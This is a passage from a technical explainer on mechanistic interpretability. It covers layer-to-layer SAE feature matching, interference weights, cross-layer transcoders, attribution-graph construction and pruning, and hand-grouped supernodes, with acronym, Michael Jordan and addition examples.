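Some new features look like logical combinations of earlier ones. For example, a feature for Estonia in layer 2 almost never fires unless two features in layer 1 are active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues read this as an approximate AND, but an AND also requires the Estonia feature to fire whenever both earlier features do, which high necessity doesn't show. In their OR examples, each earlier feature is enough for the later one to fire, but the later one might also fire without either, which an OR doesn't allow. They don't report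 how common these combinations are.

To combine pairs of features into groups, the researchers apply the Leiden algorithm, which looks for sets of features with more links to each other than expected by chance. Many of the resulting communities are simple chains with one feature per layer, but others branch. In one branching community, a layer 2 feature responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a feature two layers later responds only to evidence in court. A related algorithm put the names "Allen" and "Adams" in the same community, so a community does not always correspond to one concept.

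The team's own summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, also draws these communities for a single prompt. It shows only the features active on that prompt, but the lines between them reflect how often they fired together on many other prompts. The lines therefore don't represent effects that one feature had on another in that prompt, even though the picture looks like a circuit diagram.

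Rare features are a problem here too. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens, so they have the same problem as A and E. The method also compares features only at the same token position. On the Dallas prompt, a feature active only at "Dallas" cannot co-fire with one active only at "is", even if the first strongly affects the second through attention.

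### Matching features by direction

Counting co-firings takes a lot of text, and Laptev and colleagues do without it. They start from a residual-stream SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B, with direction $\mathbf{f}$, and compare it with the features of three other SAEs: one for the residual stream a layer earlier, and one each for the outputs of the attention and MLP in between. For each SAE $P$, they keep the highest cosine similarity:

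$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\; \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{d}^{(P)}_k$$

All directions here have length 1. If a feature has a good match only in the earlier residual stream, it was probably carried over unchanged. A good match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created the feature. Good matches in both places suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. Some features have no good match in either place. Repeating this comparison from layer to layer produces what Laptev and colleagues call a flow graph.

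The formula always returns a best match, even if no match is good. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to $\mathbf{f}$ would have a cosine of about 0.08 with it. For some of their flow graphs, Laptev and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.5 for matches in the residual stream but only 0.15 for matches in the MLP and attention outputs, which is not very far above the best random match.

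Laptev and colleagues checked the matches against real activations on four datasets, including general web text and Python code. Matched features with higher cosine similarity fired together more often, so cosine similarity is a reasonable substitute for activation statistics. But when they sorted active features by which of their matched predecessors were also active, the largest category was "From nowhere", meaning that none were. They suggest that some features fire sporadically or that the matching was wrong.

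The matches partly predict which features cause later ones to fire. Removing the most similar predecessor switched off the later feature more often than removing one picked at random from the five most similar. The researchers then used flow graphs to steer the model away from scientific concepts as it completed a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated the topic and coherence of the text. Suppressing matched features at several layers worked better than suppressing only the starting features. Promoting a topic at several layers made it stronger but often made the text less coherent. Steering more features at more layers is also a larger intervention, which may explain some of the gain.

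One flow graph may explain why, in earlier work, strongly steering a feature for London made the model write about fashion and design. The feature's matches in earlier layers had labels related to fashion. If the matches are right, the London feature still carries some of that meaning, which is missing from its label.

Directions from different layers are not strictly comparable, because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different set of vectors. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, go back to activations for this reason. They describe each feature by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by the strength of the activation. For every one of these tokens they look up the model's activation vector at one common layer, so that features from different layers become weighted clouds of points in the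 same space. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the least work needed to turn one cloud into the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from point $z_p$ to point $z_q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving it. Suppose one feature has 70% of its weight on texts about Houston and 30% on texts about Austin, another has 50% on each, and the distance between the two kinds of text is 1. Turning one feature's distribution into the other's means moving 20% of the weight a distance of 1, so $D = 0.2$. Two features can be close by this measure even if they never fire on the same token.

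Cao and colleagues had a language model judge whether matched features meant the same thing. For MLP-output SAEs in layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the judge accepted 59% of the matches from their method and 20% of those from Laptev and colleagues' cosine method. Between layers 12 and 25, it accepted 34% and 10%. The advantage was much smaller for residual-stream SAEs in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, where the judge accepted 68% and 66%. This makes sense if directions in the residual stream change little from one layer to the next.

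The same tests raise doubts about long flow graphs. Laptev and colleagues link matches between neighbouring layers instead of comparing distant layers directly. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, this lowered the cosine method's accuracy from 20% to 8%. Accumulated errors could explain the drop, since if each of the six steps is right 66% of the time, the whole chain is right $0.66^6 \approx 8\%$ of the time.

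Cao and colleagues' figures probably make their method look somewhat better than it is, because the judge worked from descriptions of the tokens that most activate each feature, and the method computes its distances from those same tokens. When they swapped each feature for its match, the model's loss was almost the same with either method (2.7478 with theirs and a slightly better 2.7477 with the cosine method, for Gemma's layers 12 and 13).

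### From co-firing to connections

Features can belong to the same family even if none of them affects the others. A feature for Texas and one for cattle ranching might fire together because both respond to the same earlier feature. Co-activation counts are also symmetric, so they can't show which of two features influences the other. The arrows in O'Neill and colleagues' trees run from general features to specific ones and don't indicate influence. When two features are in different layers, only the earlier one can affect the later one, but their correlation doesn't show whether it does.

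Balcells and colleagues switched off the earlier feature in a sample of pairs and measured the change in the later one. More similar pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak, and it was weakest for Jaccard overlap. A missing effect does not rule out a connection, because if either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one, removing just one changes nothing.

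Another way to look for connections is to read them from the weights. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that transcoders split a connection into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not. Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed part a virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$ in a cross-layer transcoder, it is

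$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell},\; \mathbf{e}_t \Big\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is what $s$ writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. On a given prompt, $s$ contributes its activation times $V_{st}$ to the input of $t$ through the residual stream. Unlike a correlation, this number has a direction, and it can be negative.

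Large virtual weights are often meaningless. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every feature has some virtual weight to almost every later one, including features that never fire together. These accidental connections are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by squeezing 100 features into 20 dimensions. When they trained the toy model twice from different random starts, the useful weights were large both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so deleting small weights would not separate them.

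There is also a clear case in a real language model, the one-layer transformer trained in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The model's largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

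Ameisen and colleagues try to filter out interference by combining the weights with co-activation statistics. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is the average contribution of $s$ over tokens, counting only tokens on which $t$ is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) also takes account of how strongly $t$ fires:

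$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}, \qquad \text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

In the constructed example, suppose that A is in an earlier layer than B and D, that it has a virtual weight of $V$ to each, and that every active feature has an activation of 1. ERA is then $0.0006V$ for B and $0.0008V$ for D, so it ranks D, the dense feature, above B. TWERA is $0.6V$ for B and about $0.0027V$ for D. D would need a virtual weight 225 times as large as B's to match B's TWERA.

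Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a cross-layer transcoder feature that makes their 18-layer research model output the name of a game. Many of its largest virtual weights lead to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removes many of these and keeps a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also moves some connections with extremely small virtual weights to the top, because their features fire together so often. A high TWERA score can therefore mostly reflect how often two features fire together, even when the connection between them is very weak.

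Turner and colleagues measured how well such filtering can work at best. They expanded their model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, then estimated how much each weight changes the model's output. They regard ERA and TWERA as approximations of this measure that take less compute. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01. The weights with the largest effects were almost all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle range. A cut-off on this score can therefore remove much of the interference, but it won't leave only the useful connections.

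Inhibition is even harder to handle. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and places suppress features that make the model say it can't answer. When suppression works completely, the two features never fire together, so both ERA and TWERA are zero however negative the virtual weight is. A family built from co-firing would also leave out the suppressed feature, even though the connection strongly affects what the model says. Interference is a much smaller problem on a single prompt, where only the few active features can contribute. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

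## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph records how much each feature active on a prompt contributed to every later active feature. Researchers can calculate these contributions because so few features are active on a single prompt. To build the graph, Ameisen and colleagues train a dictionary to replace the model's MLP layers and correct its errors on the chosen prompt. They then measure the effects between active features and remove the parts of the graph that hardly affect the output.

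### The cross-layer transcoder

Their usual dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its encoder is the same as in any other transcoder, with a separate set of features $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ reading the residual stream $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ at each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big)$$

The decoder is different. A CLT feature has a separate direction for each layer it writes to, so the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

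$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

At layer 3, for example, the estimate has three terms, one each from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. The extra decoders let one early Copenhagen feature replace a chain of similar features, but for a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

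All layers train together, on the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first penalises reconstruction errors at every layer. In the second, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder directions joined into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The formula includes the length of that vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving the activations and doubling the directions. The tanh function makes the penalty level off for strong activations, so doubling its argument from 3 to 6 adds less than 1%.

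The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features but a higher error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Researchers train the CLT once for each model and can then build as many graphs as they like.

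### Matching the model on one prompt

The simplest way to use the CLT is to run the model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's estimate, which gives what is called the replacement model. Its attention layers work as before, but the CLT now receives activations that earlier replacements have distorted, so errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest 18-layer CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, and per-layer transcoders did worse. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the 50% figure.

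A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining one particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model and record what the dictionary missed at every layer and token position:

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$$

Adding this error back as a constant restores the exact MLP output. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators in the normalisation steps. All activations and logits then match the original model's exactly on this prompt.

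This match is not evidence that the dictionary is good, because even if no feature were active, the error terms would supply every MLP output and the logits would still be right. A match on one prompt also does not guarantee that the two models would respond the same way to a change in their activations. Researchers test mechanistic faithfulness by making such changes and comparing the responses.

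Freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors makes the effects between features linear. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from different positions and multiplies it by fixed matrices, so once the weights are constant, doubling a feature's output doubles what the head carries from it. Normalisation with a constant divisor is also linear. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. The drawback is that the graph does not explain why the model attended where it did.

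### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node is one token of the prompt.
- A feature node is one active feature at one token position, so a feature that fires at both "Dallas" and "is" has two nodes.
- An error node is the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the dictionary offers no account of where the error came from.
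- An output node is the logit of one candidate for the next token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, include the most likely candidates until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a later target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\;\mathbf{e}_t$$

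Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ accounts for every route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the only route is the residual stream, $w_{s\to t}$ is the fixed virtual weight $V_{st}$, apart from the effect of normalisation. Routes through attention heads add a part that depends on the prompt, and they are the only routes between different token positions.

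For example, suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 8 at "Dallas", and two attention heads carry its output to "is", where another feature promotes "Austin". If one head's route contributes 0.3 to the virtual weight and the other's contributes 0.2, then $w_{s\to t}$ is 0.5 and the edge weight is 8 × 0.5 = 4.

The formulas for the other edges are similar. A token's embedding or an error vector takes the place of what a source feature writes. For an output node, the direction read is the one that determines the token's logit, minus the average such direction over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any equal change to all the logits, which would not affect any probability.

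The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

This follows from linearity. The feature reads a vector that is the sum of what earlier nodes wrote, and takes the dot product of that vector with $\mathbf{e}_t$. The result equals the sum of the separate dot products, one for each edge. If a feature has two incoming edges with weights 4 and −1, its input is 3, and its activation is also 3 if that is above the threshold.

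One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. This is the same kind of calculation that finds gradients in training. The computation time therefore grows with the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen limit it by tracing back from at most 7,500 of the most influential feature nodes. With per-layer transcoders, building a graph then takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model they studied (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the largest (14 billion).

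### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output over all paths through the graph. The following constructed example for the Dallas prompt has only five nodes: the token "Dallas", an error node, a Texas feature, a feature that promotes "Austin" (called "say Austin") and the output "Austin".

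| Source | Target | Edge weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas | 6 | 0.75 |
| Error | Texas | 2 | 0.25 |
| Texas | Say Austin | 4 | 0.80 |
| "Dallas" | Say Austin | −1 | 0.20 |
| Say Austin | "Austin" | 3 | 0.60 |
| Texas | "Austin" | 1 | 0.20 |
| "Dallas" | "Austin" | 1 | 0.20 |

To get the shares in the last column, take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for its target. The shares form a matrix $\hat{A}$ with one row for each target, and each row with any inputs adds up to 1:

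$$\hat{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Entries of $\hat{A}$ cover paths with one edge, entries of $\hat{A}^2$ add up all paths with two edges, and so on. The total over all lengths is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The series ends by itself because edges only lead forward. No path in the example has more than three edges.

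"Dallas" has a direct path to the output with a strength of 0.20. Its two-edge paths have strengths of 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 through Texas and 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 through "say Austin". The path through both features has a strength of 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.36. The four paths add up to an influence of 0.83. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68, "say Austin" has 0.60, and the error node has 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17. If a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average a node's influence on them, weighting each output by its token's probability.

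A node's influence is also the probability of reaching it on a random walk backwards from "Austin". At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge chosen with probability equal to that edge's share, and it stops at a node with no inputs. In the example, the walk ends at the token "Dallas" 83% of the time and at the error node 17% of the time.

Because the method uses absolute values, influence doesn't show whether a node helps or hurts. The edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is negative, yet it raises the influence of "Dallas". Two strong inputs that cancel each other out would both look important. Still, on a sample of 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than either the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

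The researchers prune the nodes first. By default, they rank them by influence and keep the smallest number that accounts for 80% of the total. In the example, the total is 0.83 + 0.68 + 0.60 + 0.17 = 2.28. "Dallas" and Texas account for 66% of it, and adding "say Austin" brings this to 93%, so they remove the error node. The researchers then recalculate the shares and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. In the example, all six edges remain, but a threshold of 90% would remove the negative one.

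Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they describe the values as arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

### How much of the computation a graph captures

Error nodes make the graph match the model exactly on the prompt, so a graph is better the less it relies on them. One measure of this is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes. In the example, it is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.17) = 0.83.

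The completeness score also gives credit for partial explanations. It is the share of all nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. (The output node itself has a weight of 1 here.) In the example, only the Texas feature receives any input from an error, and the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 1 + 0.68 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.60 + 0.68} \approx 0.93$$

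The two scores can be far apart when paths are long. Suppose a fifth of every node's input comes from errors. Completeness is then 0.8 however long the paths are, but the chance of tracing a path back to a token without meeting an error is 0.8² = 0.64 for two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for four.

Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and with per-layer transcoders for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each dictionary has 10 million features. Completeness is almost the same, at 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. The CLT's shorter paths probably explain much of this difference, because they give errors fewer chances to enter.

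In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups published a comparison of dictionaries for small open models. They found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores on GPT-2 than per-layer transcoders with about as many parameters, although the difference was not dramatic. They also trained the per-layer transcoders further to reproduce the original model's predictions. This made the predictions more similar but the graphs slightly less complete, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

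Pruning lowers both scores, because a removed node counts as an error. If someone removed "say Austin" from the example, its edge of weight 3 would now come from an error node. The replacement score would drop from 0.83 to 0.35, and completeness from 0.93 to 0.46. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a real prompt, which asks for an acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
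| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes more than three quarters of the nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Lowering it again to 0.70 removes only 28 more nodes but reduces completeness by another 0.12. No threshold is an obvious place to stop. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training a dictionary with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, and relying on pruning to remove the rest.

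Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the graph that researchers most want to see. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal to write malware after a user disguised the request with scrambled text. Almost every node at the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

### Earlier feature graphs

Other groups had already built graphs from learned features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, whose work first circulated in 2024, used SAE features from the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They also included error nodes. To estimate a node's effect, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". If $m$ measures the model's preference for "are" over "is", the simplest estimate for a node with activation $a$ is

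$$\nabla_{a}\,m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ is its value on the first prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ its value on the second. This is only an approximation, because the gradient can change between the two values. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages gradients at ten points along the way, then averaged the effects over many pairs. Their graphs therefore describe how the model handles a type of sentence, while an attribution graph describes one answer to one prompt.

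In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided the approximation in GPT-2 small by using transcoders for the MLP layers and holding attention patterns fixed. They used SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs, and removed all error nodes from the graph. They also pruned during the backward pass, stopping at any node whose effect on the output was below a threshold, so that no node's attribution included effects that passed through removed nodes. On 20 prompts about which of two people received an object, pruning this way preserved more of the answer's logit than pruning afterwards to the same number of nodes.

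Ameisen and colleagues say they build the graph using essentially the method from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, extended to cross-layer transcoders. They also added error nodes and a pruning method that considers the whole graph.

### Tools for building graphs

Researchers can now build attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open library by Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, instead of writing the code themselves. Neuronpedia offers the library through a web page that requires no programming. A user enters a prompt, and the tool computes and prunes the graph. Clicking on a feature shows the passages on which it fires most strongly and the nodes it affects most. By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

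The library can also trace the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento". A feature that raises both logits equally has no direct edge to that difference, which makes it easier to see what raises "Austin" more than "Sacramento".

The library behind Neuronpedia's graphs supports cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It also supports per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion. In 2026, Neuronpedia announced that the library could work with any model in the Transformers software after a little setup, although someone still has to train transcoders for each model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page describes an open collection for Gemma 3 that includes CLTs. For Qwen3 1.7B, Neuronpedia offers graphs that also contain attention features and show which features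 led the model to attend from one position to another.

### Why a pruned graph still needs grouping

A pruned graph is often still too large to understand. It commonly has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) applied an influence threshold to a Gemma 2 2B graph of the Dallas prompt and still had 1,182 CLT features. They cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read the graph of a single prompt.

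More pruning would not solve this, because pruning removes weak nodes and leaves strong duplicates. Suppose a dictionary splits the Texas feature in the constructed example into five features in the same layer, and "say Austin" into four. The single edge between them becomes 20 edges with an average weight of 0.2. A reader would have to look at all 20 to learn that Texas promotes "Austin".

Splitting can also make an important step look less important than it is. Suppose only the Texas feature splits, and it splits into five equal parts. Each part then has an influence of 0.68 / 5 ≈ 0.14, which is less than the error node's 0.17, although the five parts together have four times the error node's influence. At the default threshold, pruning would keep "Dallas", "say Austin", the error node and only two of the five Texas features, so the Texas step would seem to have an influence of 0.27 instead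 of 0.68. Users of circuit-tracer normally prune before they group, so a supernode may contain only some of the features that took part in a step.

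## Grouping graph nodes into supernodes by hand

After pruning, an annotator decides which of the remaining nodes belong together. In the interface that Ameisen and colleagues built, the annotator pins the nodes that seem important, then holds down a key and clicks the ones that should form a supernode. Most of the work is finding out what each feature does on the prompt.

### What an annotator looks at

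For each feature, the interface shows passages that activate it, from the strongest activations to the weakest. It also lists the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers, and the feature's strongest incoming and outgoing edges in the graph.

In early layers, the passages are often enough to label a feature. One feature on the acronym prompt fires on "digital" and similar words such as "digitize", so Ameisen and colleagues labeled it "digital". In late layers, the promoted tokens usually matter more. Another feature fires on several different tokens, but the next token in each passage is "dag", and the feature raises the logit of "dag" more than any other, so they labeled it "say dag". Even late features can be confusing. One that promotes sports has "lac" among its tokens, which makes sense only if the reader recognises it as the start of "lacrosse".

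Features in the middle layers are harder to label. One fires on the first letter of uppercase strings that don't seem to be acronyms, and the tokens it suppresses most look like pieces of acronyms. The researchers found no other pattern, so they tentatively labeled it as suppressing acronyms. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

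There is no fixed rule for grouping labeled features. Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar edges, or have similar effects on the output, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. If one member adds 4 to a later feature's input and another subtracts 4, a single arrow from the group to that feature would have a weight of zero and hide two strong effects.

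### The acronym prompt

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer research model predicts "DAG" with 99% probability. The supernode diagram has a box of cross-layer transcoder features for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's box promotes a second box for saying that word's initial in the correct position, such as "say D_" or "say \_A", and these lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG".

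The three "Digital" features are all in layer 1. Features in the same layer have no edges to each other, so they cannot promote each other, and the only preference that applies is that their effects have the same sign. This can be checked in the published graphs. The table shows the strengths of the edges from each group's members to one "say DA_" feature and one "say DAG" feature, largest first.

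| Group | Edges to "say DA_" feature | Edges to "say DAG" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0.098, 0.045, 0.017 | 0.032, 0.014, 0.008 |
| Analytics | 0.083, 0.065, 0.056, 0.047 | 0.026, 0.026, 0.016, 0.013 |
| Group | 0.007, −0.005, −0.011 | 0.023, 0.013, 0.007 |

All the "Digital" and "Analytics" features promote both "say DAG" and "say DA_". The "Group" features all push "say DAG" in the same direction, but some promote "say DA_" and others inhibit it. This probably does little harm, because the conflicting edges are tiny and "DA" contains no G. Still, features in a group can affect one later node in the same direction and another in different directions, so the annotator has to decide which later nodes matter.

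Deciding which features belong in a group is also a matter of judgement. The graph contains a fourth feature for "digital", in layer 9, which fires on the word in compound nouns. The researchers left it out of the group, although its edge to the "say DA_" feature is 0.016, almost as strong as that of the group's weakest member. They describe the "say \_A" supernode as having only one feature, but it has two in another of their graphs for the same prompt.

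The number of features in a group affects how important the group seems in an experiment. The "say D_" group has six features, while "say \_A" has only one. Reversing the "say \_A" feature (multiplying its activation by −1) has only a minor effect on the answer, though multiplying it by −5 has a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the minor effect partly to the group's size and partly to the fact that it acts on the output indirectly, through "say DA_". By contrast, reversing the "Group" features reduces the probability of "DAG" to about 1% and makes "ADA" the most likely answer, at 85%.

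### Features with unrelated meanings

The same model gives "basketball" a 65% probability as the completion of "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The supernode diagram has two main routes. Features for "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan promote features about basketball. Reversing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group changes the output a lot but affects the other group less, as expected of parallel routes.

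Some features in the "Michael Jordan" supernode fire on the full name, some on "Jordan" as a surname, and some on famous people called Michael. Others are polysemantic. One fires on Jordan and on words such as "rhythm", another on Jordan and the Old West, and a third on Jordan and on democracy in Chinese text. The supernode also includes a feature labeled "Jordan or Conditioner, especially after air". Ameisen and colleagues accept such features as long as they share something relevant to the prompt, even one that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

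The edges suggest this choice is reasonable. Eleven members of the supernode have listed edges to one of the basketball features. These edges are all positive and add up to 0.303. The four features with unrelated meanings contribute 0.062 of this, or about a fifth. A group with only the cleanly labeled features would understate how much the name contributes. However, the label "Michael Jordan" describes some of these features only on this prompt. In a text about the Old West, one of them would belong in a different group.

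The choice of members is still not entirely consistent. The group's full label is "Michael Jordan and celebrities", but it excludes a feature for famous athletes and coaches that has an edge of 0.020 to the same basketball feature. It also excludes a "wild west" feature with an edge of 0.017, but includes the feature for Jordan and the Old West, which has an edge of only 0.013.

The "basketball discussion" supernode only partly meets the goal that members promote each other. The same basketball feature belongs to this group and gets its strongest input, 0.201, from another member. But three other members, with labels about basketball players, skills and shooting percentages, have negative edges to it that add up to −0.049. The group still reinforces itself overall, so a reader of the diagram would have no reason to suspect that some members inhibit others.

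### Checking labels on every addition problem

Researchers can check a feature on every addition problem with two numbers from 0 to 99, because there are only 10,000 of them, whereas they can't check a feature for Michael Jordan on every possible text. Ameisen and colleagues did this to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". For each cross-layer transcoder feature active at "=", they plotted its activation on all 10,000 problems as a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers produces stripes, and one that responds to their sum produces diagonal lines. A feature for particular pairs of numbers produces separate points, which repeat across the grid if only the last digits matter.

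The resulting supernodes form separate routes for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a group written as "\_6 + \_9", which promotes features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call the group's members lookup table features because they store what to do with a particular pair of inputs. The other routes produce an estimate of around 92, which combines with the last digit to give 95.

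Before they had the grids, the researchers labeled these features from ordinary passages and made many mistakes. For example, they mistook a "\_6 + \_9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the text. On 36 + 59, both kinds of feature are active and both favour an answer ending in 5. On 17 + 28, only the second would be active, because the sum ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9. They also confused approximate features of different scales, and sometimes could not tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the dataset.

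Putting "\_6 + \_9" and "sum ends in 5" in the same supernode would hide a step that the model cannot do without. If a feature reads the two numbers $a$ and $b$ directly, its input before the threshold has a separate part for each number:

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

Suppose the feature fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A general feature for a sum of 5 needs an intermediate step, which the lookup table features provide.

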